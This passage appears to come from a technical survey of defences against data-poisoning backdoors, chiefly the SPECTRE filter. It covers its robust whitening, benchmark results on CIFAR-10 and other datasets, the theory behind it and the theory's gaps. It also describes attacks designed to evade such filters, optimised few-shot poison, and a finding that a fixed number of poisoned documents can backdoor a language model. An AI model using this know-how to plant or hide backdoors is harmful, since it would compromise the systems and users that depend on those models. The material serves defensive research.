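The likely reason is overfitting. The method fits the suspicious direction to the inspected images, so even clean inspected images tend to score higher along it than the trusted images, which were not used in the fit. A defender could reduce this effect by fitting the direction on one half of the class and scoring the other half.

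Losing these images reduced overall accuracy only slightly. After retraining, accuracy on clean test images was 94.6%, compared with 94.9% when Yang and colleagues removed exactly the poisoned images. In the target class, accuracy was 93.0%, compared with 95.3%.

### Finding the target class

Tran and colleagues filter every class, so they do not need to know which one is poisoned. If they assume 250 poisoned images, they remove 375 from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. If only one class is poisoned, at least 3,500 of the 3,750 images removed are clean.

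Hayase and colleagues run their search for k on every class and filter only the class with the highest mean QUE score. This identified the target class in every attack that had succeeded on more than 33% of triggered images.

However, the rule always picks a class, so on an unpoisoned dataset the filter would remove only clean images. If there were two target classes, it would filter just one. The defender could retrain and repeat, but the rule has no stopping condition. A fixed minimum score would be hard to choose because scores vary so much between attacks. The highest mean score exceeded 100 in one attack with 500 poisoned images, but all ten classes scored roughly between 1 and 4 in a three-way attack with 125 poisoned images.

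Wang and colleagues instead use a ratio to narrow down the target class. In their setting, each point is the average feature vector a client sends for a label. For each candidate label, they divide the average QUE score above the cutoff by the average below it, then average this ratio over 50 training rounds. They keep the 20% of labels with the highest ratios. They tested the rule on handwritten digits with 30% of clients malicious, running each setting 20 times. It always kept the true target when there were nine or fewer candidate labels, but sometimes missed it when there were ten.

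With ten labels, the rule keeps two, whether or not either is under attack. The ratio is high even for clean data, because it compares the highest scores with the rest. It is about 7 for a Gaussian class scored along one direction, with the top 7.5% above the cutoff. The ratio is therefore informative only when compared between labels.

Under the screening rule of Yang and colleagues, it is possible for no class to be suspicious. For each class, they estimate the strength of the shift that a group of its images share. They subtract the median strength over all classes and divide by the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a class from that median. They call a class suspicious if the result exceeds 10. On the unpoisoned versions of three datasets, the rule flagged no class, so the method removed nothing.

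Their method needs this screening. Without it, the share of clean images flagged rose from at most 1.96% to between 47% and 63%, while the share of poison found hardly changed. The overfitting that causes some clean images to be flagged in one class would otherwise affect every class.

| Rule | On an unpoisoned dataset | With several target classes |
|---|---|---|
| Filter every class | Removes clean images from all of them | Filters each target |
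| Highest mean QUE score | Removes clean images from one class | Filters one target |
| Highest QUE ratios | Keeps a fifth of the labels as suspects | Finds at most that many targets |
| Screening against the median class | Flagged nothing in three datasets | Can flag several if most classes are clean |

Yang and colleagues assume a single target class and leave multiple targets to future work. Their formula should still work with a few. If seven of ten classes have shift strengths spread evenly between 0.9 and 1.1, and the three poisoned classes have strength 3, each poisoned class scores about 20 and the rule flags it. But if five clean classes have strength 1 and five poisoned classes have strength 3, the median is 2 and the typical distance from it is 1, so each poisoned class scores 1 and the rule flags none of them.

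## SPECTRE as a whole and its test results

SPECTRE combines projection, robust estimation, whitening, QUE scoring and a cutoff in one procedure. The defender supplies the training set and m, a guess at the number of poisoned images. Hayase and colleagues use β = 4 throughout. The full procedure is:

1. Train a network on the whole dataset and extract every image's features from a middle layer.
2. For each class, and for each number of dimensions k up to some maximum:
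   - Centre the features and project them onto their top k principal components.
   - Pair off the points and run the covariance filter on the differences. Whiten the points with the result and run the mean filter on them.
   - Centre and whiten the points with the two estimates, compute their QUE scores, and set aside the 1.5m images with the highest scores.
   - Whiten the whole class, including the images set aside, by the ordinary covariance of the remaining images, and record the mean QUE score.
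3. Find the class and the k with the highest recorded mean.
4. Delete the 1.5m images set aside for that class and k.
5. Retrain the network from scratch on the rest.

With ten classes and up to 100 dimensions, step 2 runs the robust estimator up to 1,000 times. The total computation is still moderate. In Hayase and colleagues' experiments, all the filtering took about 200 CPU-core hours, and training and retraining the networks took about 100 GPU hours.

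### Tests on CIFAR-10

The experiments use a 32-layer residual network (ResNet) and three families of attack, all with "deer" as the target class:

- **Pixel attacks.** These are the truck attack described earlier and its two-way and three-way versions, which divide the poison among several pixels.
- **Periodic attacks.** The trigger is a pattern of stripes added to truck pictures. The two-way version uses horizontal stripes on half of the poisoned images and vertical stripes on the other half.
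- **Label-consistent attacks.** The attacker takes real deer pictures and makes them hard to recognise, either by adding adversarial noise or by blending them with another class through a generative network. Each picture also gets a small black-and-white patch in every corner. The network learns to rely on the patch because the rest of the picture is difficult.

Hayase and colleagues compared SPECTRE with the spectral-signature filter and with activation clustering, which splits the features of a class into two clusters and treats one as poisoned. They gave activation clustering an advantage by specifying which cluster had the larger share of poison. Each filter removed 1.5 times as many images as were actually poisoned. The table gives the attack success rate after retraining for some of the attacks.

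| Attack | Poisoned images | No filter | Spectral signatures | Clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-way pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| 1-way pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |
| 1-way pixel | 62 | 33.1% | 51.9% | 29.7% | 0.0% |
| 3-way pixel | 500 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| 3-way pixel | 125 | 61.6% | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.0% |
| 1-way periodic | 500 | 97.5% | 97.6% | 98.7% | 0.4% |
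| 1-way periodic | 62 | 74.4% | 76.4% | 72.2% | 0.1% |
| 2-way periodic | 125 | 88.1% | 86.8% | 82.9% | 0.0% |

SPECTRE kept the attack success rate at or below 0.4% in all 20 pixel and periodic attacks that used 62 to 500 poisoned images, although a few of these attacks had hardly worked even without a defense. Accuracy on clean test images stayed between 92.5% and 93.5%. In the largest three-way pixel attack, the filter missed 14 of the 500 poisoned images, but the backdoor still disappeared.

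Smaller differences in the table mean little, because Hayase and colleagues trained only one network per setting. In the one-way pixel attack with 125 poisoned images, the spectral-signature filter removed none of them, and the attack success rate rose from 62.7% to 83.4%. Much of that increase was probably chance variation between training runs. Hayase and colleagues attribute such increases to the loss of clean images, but removing 188 clean images raised the poison rate only from 2.4% to 2.5%.

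For the label-consistent attacks, the researchers counted the poisoned images removed and did not retrain the model. SPECTRE removed every poisoned image in all 12 attacks that used 62 to 500 of them. In the attacks with 62 poisoned images, the spectral-signature filter removed none and clustering removed at most five, even though one of these attacks succeeded 86% of the time.

### What robust whitening contributes

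To measure the effect of whitening, Hayase and colleagues ran the filter without whitening, with whitening based on the class's ordinary covariance, and with robust whitening. All three versions chose k automatically and used QUE scores. The table shows how many poisoned images each version removed for nine of the 18 attacks tested.

| Attack | Poisoned images | No whitening | Ordinary whitening | Robust whitening |
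|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-way pixel | 500 | 471 | 471 | 500 |
| 1-way pixel | 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| 3-way pixel | 500 | 153 | 336 | 490 |
| 3-way pixel | 125 | 0 | 37 | 123 |
| 1-way periodic | 500 | 19 | 421 | 493 |
| 2-way periodic | 500 | 457 | 407 | 493 |
| 2-way periodic | 125 | 0 | 0 | 124 |
| Label-consistent, adversarial noise | 125 | 1 | 125 | 125 |
| Label-consistent, generative blend | 125 | 79 | 124 | 125 |

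Across all 18 attacks, filtering removed an average of 41% of the poison without whitening, 70% with ordinary whitening and 99% with robust whitening. In the six attacks with 125 images, the averages were 11%, 54% and 99%.

Ordinary whitening was enough for most of the label-consistent attacks. But in the pixel and periodic attacks it usually left enough poison to keep a backdoor working, and in the two-way periodic attack with 500 images it did worse than no whitening. Masking can explain these failures.

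The counts for the complete filter differ from those in the main results by up to six images, too few to affect the comparison. For the one-way pixel attack with 125 images, for example, the count is 124 in this test and 122 in the main results. A larger limitation is that the test includes only one robust estimator. A simpler one, such as the minimum covariance determinant, might do as well against these attacks.

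### Other pairs of classes

All the results so far have "deer" as the target class. Hayase and colleagues repeated the pixel attacks on nine other pairs of classes, where SPECTRE was less reliable.

| Attack | Poisoned images | Average share removed | Fewest removed | Highest attack success rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-way pixel | 500 | 99.6% | 493 | 7.2% |
| 1-way pixel | 125 | 98.3% | 118 | 7.5% |
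| 3-way pixel | 500 | 84.6% | 300 | 57.6% |
| 3-way pixel | 125 | 47.7% | 0 | 66.8% |

The filter worked on every pair when the attack used a single trigger. In the three-way attacks with 125 poisoned images, it removed at least 108 for four pairs but at most 47 for the other five. Trucks labelled "deer" are one of the easier cases, since the filter removed 122 of 125 in the main results.

Whether the backdoor survives depends on more than the number of poisoned images left. The attack still succeeded 57.6% of the time when 126 airplanes remained among the trucks, but only 4.8% of the time when 200 frogs remained among the birds.

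The undefended success rates in this experiment are less trustworthy than the removal counts. In all four attacks, the rate for automobiles labelled "horse" is identical to the rate for birds labelled "dog", which is probably a copying error.

### An independent test

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, tested SPECTRE against six standard attacks on CIFAR-10. They used a 20-layer network and 150 poisoned images, about 3% of the target class, and averaged the results of three runs.

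| Trigger | Removed by spectral signatures | Removed by SPECTRE | Attack success rate without a filter | After SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 98.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 0.8% |
| Faint picture blended over the image | 53.8% | 96.4% | 89.0% | 5.7% |
| Hidden pattern that differs for each image (ISSBA) | 63.5% | 100.0% | 95.3% | 1.0% |
| Visible pattern that depends on the image (Dynamic) | 87.8% | 99.8% | 97.5% | 7.7% |
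| Patch on correctly labelled images | 94.4% | 100.0% | 93.6% | 1.6% |
| Patch that works only on one source class (TaCT) | 62.9% | 100.0% | 96.5% | 1.7% |

SPECTRE discarded only about 0.2% of the clean images in each case. The Dynamic attack's remaining 7.7% success rate is unlikely to come from poisoned images left in the training data, because the filter missed fewer than one per run on average. A strong trigger can also cause a network to misclassify images even if the network never learned the trigger.

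The setup favoured the filters somewhat. Data augmentation can change how visible the poison is, so Qi and colleagues trained networks with and without augmentation and reported the better result for the defence. They also set the cutoff from the true number of poisoned images. On a dataset without poison, SPECTRE removed 1.5% of the images, and accuracy was 91.6% instead of 92.0%.

Qi and colleagues also designed two attacks to evade filters of this kind. SPECTRE removed 6.9% of the poison from the first attack and none from the second. After retraining, the attacks succeeded 69.0% and 94.8% of the time, respectively.

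The results for standard attacks did not hold on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic sign images. SPECTRE removed all the poison from a patch attack but none from the blended, Dynamic and TaCT attacks. The spectral-signature filter removed between 71% and 98% of the poison from those three, but it discarded 17.8% of the clean images.

Three results of exactly zero suggest that SPECTRE chose the wrong class. It filters only the class with the highest mean QUE score, while the spectral-signature filter removes images from every class. GTSRB has more classes than CIFAR-10, and its classes vary in size, so scores may be harder to compare between classes. Qi and colleagues don't report which class SPECTRE chose, so this explanation is untested.

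On Imagenette, a ten-class selection of larger photographs, SPECTRE removed all the poisoned images in both standard attacks tested. In one of them, it also removed 9.9% of the clean images, far more than a cutoff of 1.5 times the number of poisoned images should allow.

### Distilled datasets

Dataset distillation compresses a large training set into a few synthetic images that train a network nearly as well. For example, 100 synthetic images can replace the 50,000 in CIFAR-10. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies a dishonest distillation service that builds a trigger into the synthetic images and keeps adjusting it during distillation.

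SPECTRE received only the target class, with equal numbers of clean and poisoned images. Its accuracy over 16 combinations of dataset, network and distillation method ranged from 20% to 100% and averaged 61%, compared with an expected 50% for guessing. It separated the two groups perfectly in two cases, both with pictures of house numbers, but its accuracy was 50% or lower in eight others.

Liu and colleagues conclude that SPECTRE is unreliable against their attack, but their test doesn't meet the conditions the method needs to work. When half the points are poisoned, there is no clean majority for a robust estimator to find. The synthetic sets also typically have only ten images per class, far fewer than covariance estimation needs.

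### Small leaks in continual training

Wang and colleagues, two of whom also developed SPECTRE, tested it in federated learning, where the data stays with many separate clients. They let training continue indefinitely. In each round, the filter examines the clients' average feature vectors and excludes suspicious clients.

With 15% of the clients malicious, the attack success rate against SPECTRE reached 0.99 on handwritten characters after 1,200 rounds. On CIFAR-10 it reached 0.76 with 15% malicious clients and 0.91 with 45%. Seven other defences did worse on CIFAR-10 at 15%, with rates between 0.88 and 0.94. Even with 3% malicious clients, every existing defence tested on the handwritten characters failed within 12,000 rounds, though SPECTRE took the longest to fail.

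Wang and colleagues call the cause backdoor leakage. No filter catches everything, and the model keeps what it learns from each poisoned update that gets through. Suppose 15 of the 100 clients in each round are malicious and the filter stops 99% of them. One malicious client then gets through about every seven rounds, or 180 over 1,200 rounds. When a defender cleans a fixed dataset once, the number of poisoned images left behind does not grow and is often too small to create a backdoor.

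The remedy keeps SPECTRE but limits how long the protected model trains. A backbone model learns from all clients and probably acquires the backdoor. A shadow model learns only from clients that pass the filter, and the server stops its training before the effects of attackers missed by the filter accumulate. Whenever the backbone assigns an input to the suspected target class, the shadow model makes the final decision.

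This combination reduced the attack success rate to 0.007 on the handwritten characters and 0.014 on CIFAR-10 when 15% of clients were malicious. The server has to train a new shadow model whenever the data for the target class changes noticeably.

### Reading the 2026 comparison

Yang and colleagues ran the broadest recent test of SPECTRE in 2026, in a comparison of nine detectors. They gave SPECTRE the target class and the number of poisoned images. On average across the attacks on each dataset, it detected 86% of the poisoned images on CIFAR-10 and 66% on both CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

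The moderate decline in these averages on harder datasets may partly reflect how much of a class is poisoned. Yang and colleagues give most poison rates as shares of the whole training set, but SPECTRE works within one class. CIFAR-100 has only 500 clean images per class, so a dirty-label attack that poisons 1% of the training set puts about 500 poisoned images in a class with 500 clean ones. At 5%, there are about 2,500 poisoned images, which make up 83% of the class.

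The detection rates therefore need comparing with chance. The reported detection and false-positive rates together imply that SPECTRE removed about as many images as there were poisoned ones, instead of the usual 1.5 times that number. Suppose a class holds m poisoned and c clean images, and someone removes m of them at random. The expected share of the poison removed is

$$\frac{m}{m+c}=\varepsilon,$$

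the poison rate of the class. In the 5% attacks on CIFAR-100, this is 83.3%. SPECTRE's reported detection rates in those three attacks were 81.7%, 82.8% and 82.9%, slightly worse than random removal.

Any method that removes 2,500 images from a class with 2,500 poisoned and 500 clean images will also catch at least 2,000 of the poisoned ones, or 80%. A reported rate of 82.8% means that SPECTRE removed about 430 of the 500 clean images. The usual cutoff, which removes 1.5 times as many images as were poisoned, would have deleted the entire class and scored 100%.

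The next table groups all 30 of Yang and colleagues' tests by the poison rate within the class. They do not report these rates or the chance levels, but both can be calculated from the dataset sizes.

| Poison rate in the class (ε) | Tests | SPECTRE's average detection | Random removal | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–10% | 8 | 97% | 9–10% | 0% |
| 17–38% | 7 | 79% | 17–38% | 0% |
| 50% | 6 | 39% | 50% | 0% |
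| 67% | 5 | 64% | 67% | 50% |
| 83% | 3 | 82% | 83% | 80% |
| 91% | 1 | 91% | 91% | 90% |

In half the tests, poison makes up at least half of the class. Random removal would average about 19% on CIFAR-10, 55% on CIFAR-100 and 60% on Tiny ImageNet, so SPECTRE's 66% on the last two is only a little better than chance.

SPECTRE's results at a poison rate of 50% are mostly well below chance. In a blended attack on CIFAR-100, it removed 20% of the poison and about 80% of the clean images in the class. The robust estimator probably treated the poisoned images as the clean ones, perhaps because the poisoned images form a tighter group. On Tiny ImageNet, SPECTRE's detection rate was 50.8% in two attacks with a poison rate of 67%, which means it removed all but about eight of the 500 clean images.

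In seven of the eight tests where poison made up at most a tenth of the class, SPECTRE detected between 94.8% and 100% of it, in line with the earlier results. The eighth test used a version of the blended attack that Qi and colleagues designed to evade filters. In that test, SPECTRE knew the target class and detected 83.4% of the 500 poisoned images.

SPECTRE also failed in some cases where most images were clean. In the WaNet attack on CIFAR-10, which slightly warps images, the poison rate was 33% and SPECTRE detected only 54% of the poison, leaving more than 1,100 poisoned images in the data.

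A few entries don't fit the pattern. SPECTRE detected 93% of the poison in one attack on CIFAR-100 with a poison rate of 50%, so it does not always fail without a clean majority. For COMBAT, a clean-label attack on half of a CIFAR-10 class, Yang and colleagues report that SPECTRE flagged 32.90% of all clean images. It could not have flagged that many if it filtered only the target class, which held about 5% of the clean images. The detection rate implies 3.29%, so the decimal point is probably misplaced. Correcting it would lower SPECTRE's average false-positive rate on CIFAR-10 from 3.09% to 0.62%. For the BAAT attack on CIFAR-10, the detection rate implies a false-positive rate of 0.03%, but the table gives 0.00%.

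The comparison still shows a real advantage of Yang and colleagues' method, which found nearly all the poison in every test. It uses trusted images to identify the clean group, even when that group is the minority. However, a defender would hardly need a detector to notice the largest of these attacks, because the 5% attacks on CIFAR-100 make one class about six times as large as the others.

### Other recent benchmarks

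In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and ran more than 3,000 experiments. They tested the spectral-signature filter but not SPECTRE. On the smaller datasets, the filter usually preserved accuracy on clean images but did not reduce the attack success rate.

Abad and colleagues poisoned 0.5%, 1%, 5% or 20% of the whole training set. In a dirty-label attack on CIFAR-100, poison then makes up roughly 33%, 50%, 83% or 95% of the target class, so a filter that relies on a clean majority has a fair chance only at the lowest rate. They also found that over 73% of the defences they reviewed had been evaluated on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and that only about 58% of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defence.

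*RPP* (2026) reports that the spectral-signature filter detected 93.1% of the poisoned examples in a patch attack but only 12.1% in Narcissus, a clean-label attack. Across ten attacks, the filter flagged between 4% and 20% of the clean examples.

Researchers have also applied spectral filters to models that process program code. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) found no setting that worked against every attack. Detection improved with more eigenvectors at low poison rates and with fewer at high ones, which agrees with Hayase and colleagues' finding that weak attacks require more dimensions.

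The same study checked which detection measures predict whether a backdoor survives retraining. The false-positive rate had almost no correlation with the attack success rate after filtering. The best predictor was the share of clean examples among those the filter kept.

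## What the theory guarantees about the points removed

The theorem that Hayase and colleagues cite for the poison filter SPECTRE concerns only the accuracy of its estimates of the clean mean and covariance. Accurate estimates do not imply that the filter removes the poisoned images, and removing those images does not imply that a network retrained on the rest has no backdoor. Their evidence for the removal and for the absence of a backdoor comes from experiments.

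### Accurate estimates without removal

Suppose a defender knows the exact mean and covariance of the clean data and the direction in which the poison lies. After whitening, the clean images have mean 0 and variance 1 in that direction, and the poisoned images have mean 1.5 and variance 1. The class has 5,000 images, of which 250 are poisoned. If the defender removes the 375 images with the largest squared projections, about 88 of those removed are poisoned. About 162 poisoned images stay in the training set, which is more than the 125 with which the truck attack succeeded 63% of the time.

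An accurate mean doesn't require removing any points either, as in the earlier example of a clump 4 units from the clean mean. Dong and colleagues state the general condition as a lemma about weights on the points. If the weighted data has bounded variance in every direction, and the reweighting took no more weight from clean points than from bad ones, then the weighted mean has an error of order √ε. The second condition holds when nothing is removed, because neither group loses any weight.

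### The separation lemma

Tran and colleagues proved that, for the spectral-signature filter, if ‖Δ‖² is at least 6σ²/ε, some cutoff on the distance from the overall mean along the top principal component v has all but a fraction ε of the clean points below it and all but a fraction ε of the poisoned points above it. Here Δ is the difference between the two groups' means, and σ² bounds the variance of both groups in every direction.

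The proof starts from the covariance identity for two groups. The variance along v is at least the variance along Δ, because v is the top component, and this gives

$$(v\cdot\Delta)^2 \ge \|\Delta\|^2-\frac{\sigma^2}{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

Along v, the clean mean lies ε|v·Δ| from the overall mean and the poisoned mean lies (1 − ε)|v·Δ| from it. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, says that at most a fraction ε of a group lies more than σ/√ε from its own mean. A suitable cutoff therefore exists if (1 − 2ε)|v·Δ| is at least 2σ/√ε. Combining the two bounds gives the requirement

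$$\|\Delta\|^2 \ge \frac{\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}\left(\frac{4}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}+\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}\right).$$

A constant of 6 is just large enough at ε = 0.05, where the bracket is 5.99, but too small at ε = 0.1, where the bracket is 7.4. Tran and colleagues state the constant 6 for every ε below one half. Their printed proof uses a cruder bound on v·Δ, which would allow up to 5.8ε of the poison to fall on the wrong side of the cutoff. They say they did not try to optimise the constants, and the correction doesn't change how the required distance grows as ε shrinks.

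The lemma does not guarantee that the usual filter removes all the poison. At ε = 0.05 it allows 5% of the 4,750 clean images, or 237, to lie beyond the cutoff, and all of them could rank above the poisoned images. The filter removes 375 images, so in the worst case it would remove those 237 clean images and only 138 poisoned ones, leaving 112 poisoned images in the data. Tran and colleagues also give a version for finite samples, which replaces the constant 6 with 10 and needs on the order of d log(n)/ε points. For 4,096 features that is about 1.1 million images, ignoring constants.

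Much of this weakness comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which guarantees that 95% of any distribution lies within 4.5 standard deviations of the mean. For a Gaussian, about 2 standard deviations are enough.

### The theorem for robust whitening

Wang and colleagues assume Gaussian features and get a much stronger result, which they call the first theoretical justification for defences based on robust covariance estimation. They model the points as independent draws from a mixture of two Gaussians, with a fraction ε from the poisoned one. After whitening by the clean covariance, the poison's variance is at most ξ < 1 in every direction, so the poisoned points vary less than the clean ones.

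The defender can pick any exponent m. If ε is small enough, the sample is large enough, and the Mahalanobis separation satisfies

$$\rho \ge c_m\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)+\xi},$$

then with probability at least 9/10 the poisoned fraction of the points that remain after filtering is at most c′ₘεᵐ. The constants cₘ and c′ₘ depend only on m. With ε = 0.05, m = 3 and c′ₘ = 1, the fraction is 0.000125, or about 0.6 of a point in a class of 5,000 that started with 250 poisoned ones.

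The proof follows the filter:

1. **Covariance error.** The robust estimate has a relative error of order ε log(1/ε), so the earlier three-term formula for the covariance of the whitened class holds up to an error of that order.
2. **Alignment.** The Davis–Kahan theorem then gives the earlier bound on the angle between the top component v and the whitened difference of means Δ̃. Under the condition on ρ, the projection v·Δ̃ is at least half the length of Δ̃.
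3. **Gaussian tail.** Let T be the cutoff on the squared projection. The poisoned points have mean v·Δ̃ along v and variance at most about ξ, so the chance that one of them survives is at most the chance that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds x = (v·Δ̃ − √T)/√ξ. Call that chance Q(x).

The lemma for the last step has a slip. As printed, it bounds the poisoned fraction of the remaining points by a constant times εnQ(x), which is a number of points and grows with the size of the class. The repair is short. About εnQ(x) poisoned points survive, and the filter removes at most 1.5εn points in total, so the poisoned fraction is at most

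$$\frac{\varepsilon\,Q(x)}{1-1.5\varepsilon}.$$

Since Q(x) is at most e^(−x²/2), the fraction is at most εᵐ/(1 − 1.5ε) once x² reaches 2(m − 1) log(1/ε). At ε = 0.05 the factor 1/(1 − 1.5ε) is only 1.08, so c′ₘ is close to 1 in this step. The constant cₘ matters more because it sets how far out the poison must lie.

Wang and colleagues don't give a value for cₘ, but we can work out the best case, in which the estimates are exact and v points straight at the poison. At ε = 0.05, the cutoff is then at most 2.24 clean standard deviations from the mean, and the following separations are sufficient.

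| Exponent m | Poisoned images left, out of 250 | Separation if ξ = 0.25 | Separation if ξ is close to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 4.1 | 5.9 |

The proof guarantees only that v keeps half of the separation. If v kept no more than that, the values in the last two columns would double. A modest increase in separation removes far more poison because Gaussian tails fall off quickly.

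### How many points the theorem needs

The theorem requires on the order of d²/ε³ points, 1/ε times as many as the covariance estimate alone needs. At ε = 0.05, with constants set to 1, that is 134 billion images for 4,096 features and 3.2 million for 20. A CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 images, which is too few even for one feature.

The theory bounds the fraction of the sample that remains poisoned, so a larger sample also allows more poisoned images to remain. With 3.2 million images in 20 dimensions, an exponent of 3 allows 400. In general, a sample of d²/ε³ images allows ε³ × d²/ε³ = d² poisoned images, whatever the poison rate. This matters because Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents, rather than their fraction, decides whether a language model acquires a backdoor. When they resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model with poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, attacks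 succeeded at similar rates once the model had seen the same number of poisoned examples.

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) proved a similar result for linear classifiers whose clean data leaves some feature directions unused. An attacker can put the trigger in an unused direction, and the number of poisoned examples needed doesn't depend on the amount of clean data.

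A defender can lower this bound by choosing a higher exponent. With m = 5, the bound for 3.2 million images falls from 400 to one, but the best-case separation rises from 5.1 to 6.6, so the defender can control the count only when the poison lies farther out.

### Where the theorem and the filter differ

The theorem applies to the score with β = ∞, which uses only the top component. Wang and colleagues set β to 4 in their experiments, as Hayase and colleagues do. The two scores can give very different results, as the one-way pixel attack with 500 images showed.

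The theorem also has no projection step, but in practice Wang and colleagues project to 32 dimensions, using components computed with the poison still in the data. If that projection removes the poison direction, ρ can fall to zero, where the theorem gives no guarantee.

The theorem assumes that the poison follows a single Gaussian, which excludes attacks with several triggers. Suppose there are three equal groups of poisoned points, each shifted by a distance s in a direction perpendicular to the other two. Their common mean lies s/√3 from the clean mean, so ρ² = s²/3. But the gaps between the groups also give the poison a variance of at least s²/3 in two directions, so ξ is at least as large as ρ². The condition then fails for any cₘ of 1 or more, however far out the three groups lie. SPECTRE removed nearly all of the poison in the three-way attacks on trucks and deer, so the theorem can't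 explain that result.

The guarantee depends on the Gaussian shape even with one group. In the table's case with m = 3 and ξ close to 1, an average of 0.6 poisoned images survive. If an attacker could choose any distribution in feature space with the same mean and variance, they could place a ninth of the poison just inside the cutoff, and 28 images would survive. The robust estimate would still work against such an attacker, but the last step of the proof would fail because it needs the Gaussian assumption.

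A guarantee that holds with probability 9/10 is normal in theoretical statistics, where one can usually raise that probability by repeating the procedure on new samples. A defender who has only one dataset and faces a determined attacker would want a lower probability of failure.

Guarantees for other detectors are also conditional. *RPP* is guaranteed to detect a poisoned example if the trigger exceeds a certain size. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) assumes that its scores separate poisoned from clean examples at given rates, and bounds how far a finite sample can fall short of those rates. With 250 independent poisoned examples, the share detected has less than a 1% chance of falling more than ten percentage points below the assumed rate. The paper states that this guarantee covers only the split of the data, not the attack success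 rate or the accuracy after training.

### From removal to a clean model

How much poison a network tolerates depends on the attack. In one test by Tran and colleagues, 24 ordinary poisoned images, made by stamping a trigger on a picture, stayed in the "cat" class. The retrained network classified 0.2% of triggered images as the attacker intended, compared with 0.1% for a network trained on clean data.

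Hayase and Oh optimised the poisoned images instead in *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels* (2022). They approximated network training with a simpler model that has a closed-form solution, and adjusted the images until that model learned the backdoor. They then trained a real network on images of trucks and deer, including about 4,000 clean images of each.

| Poisoned images | Attack success, ordinary images | Attack success, optimised images |
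|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9% | 11.0% |
| 3 | 7.6% | 35.2% |
| 10 | 21.3% | 72.1% |
| 30 | 49.6% | 90.7% |

Without any poison the rate was 5.5%. Ten images are 0.25% of the class, which equals the fraction that Wang and colleagues' theorem allows at ε = 0.05 and m = 2. A quadratic reduction in poison is therefore not enough against this attack. Hayase and Oh's analysis also suggests that poisoned images are more effective the closer they are to clean ones. A filter is most likely to miss the poisoned images that are closest to the clean data in the features it uses, so the images it misses might be more effective than average, though nobody seems to have tested this.

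Manoj and Blum studied the general link between filtering data and training clean models. They measure a classifier by its robust loss, the share of examples it gets wrong when an adversary may apply any trigger from a known set. Suppose at most a third of the data is poisoned, and a filter keeps nearly all the clean examples and leaves a set on which some classifier has a small robust loss. Minimising the robust loss on that set then yields a classifier that resists every trigger in the known set. Conversely, they proved that a learning algorithm that resists backdoors when a fraction 2α of its data are outliers can be turned into a filter for data with a fraction α of outliers, for α up to 1/6.

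Huang and colleagues cite this equivalence to support simply removing suspicious data. In their test on image-caption models, removing the 10% of examples with the highest outlier scores brought the attack success rate below 1% for most triggers. But the theorem requires the defender to know the set of possible triggers and train against all of them, which may be computationally infeasible for a neural network. The theorem doesn't cover ordinary retraining on filtered data, which is what SPECTRE does.

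### Early stopping

Wang and colleagues stop training early to get a clean model from the filtered dataset. They rely on a theorem from *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2019). The theorem covers a network with one hidden layer, trained on inputs that form tight clusters, where every input in a cluster has the same true label. Early in training, gradient descent fits the patterns that most of each cluster shares. Fitting a few wrong labels requires moving the weights much farther from their starting point, which takes many more steps. If training stops in time, the network predicts the true label for every input near a cluster centre, including the mislabelled training examples.

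The share of wrong labels in each cluster must be at most an eighth of the gap between neighbouring label values. For L classes with labels spaced evenly from −1 to 1, this limit is 1/(4(L − 1)), or 2.8% for ten classes and 0.25% for a hundred, so the theorem allows more poison than the filter is meant to leave behind.

The truck attack shows that ordinary training is far from this setting. With 125 poisoned images, about 2.4% of the truck pictures carried the wrong label, yet the attack succeeded 63% of the time. Real networks train for longer than the theorem allows, and their inputs are not in tight clusters. With ten clusters and the constants set to 1, the theorem would require inputs of length 1 to lie within about 0.002 of their cluster centre.

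Wang and colleagues also apply the limit on the poisoned share to the whole training set, while the original theorem requires it to hold in every cluster. An attacker who takes all the source pictures from one of ten equal clusters could keep the overall share at 2.8% and mislabel about 22% of that cluster. Their corollary would need an extra assumption that the poison is spread across clusters.

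A more basic problem is that the theorem treats poison as label noise. For the theorem to apply, a triggered truck must stay close enough to the truck cluster that the network still treats it as a truck, so the trigger must have almost no effect on the network. But a backdoor works because the network learns the trigger as a separate feature. Li and colleagues did find that early stopping works well against random label errors. On handwritten digits, a network trained with half of the labels corrupted still recovered nearly all the true ones. But random errors have no common mark that the network could learn.

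Wang and colleagues found that the poison rate determines which task the network learns first. On handwritten characters with 3% of clients malicious, the network reached 99% accuracy while the attack success rate was still at most 1%. When 25% were malicious, it learned the backdoor before the main task. Filtering therefore complements early stopping, because it can lower the poison rate enough for early stopping to help.

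### Robust training without exact removal

*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) applies the mean filter to gradients instead of features, to protect the trained parameters directly. The gradient of an example is the direction in which a small change of the parameters would raise the loss on that example fastest. The algorithm trains a model, computes the gradient of every example at the trained parameters, and finds the direction in which these gradients vary most. If the variance in that direction is too large, it removes examples with large squared projections onto it, retrains and repeats.

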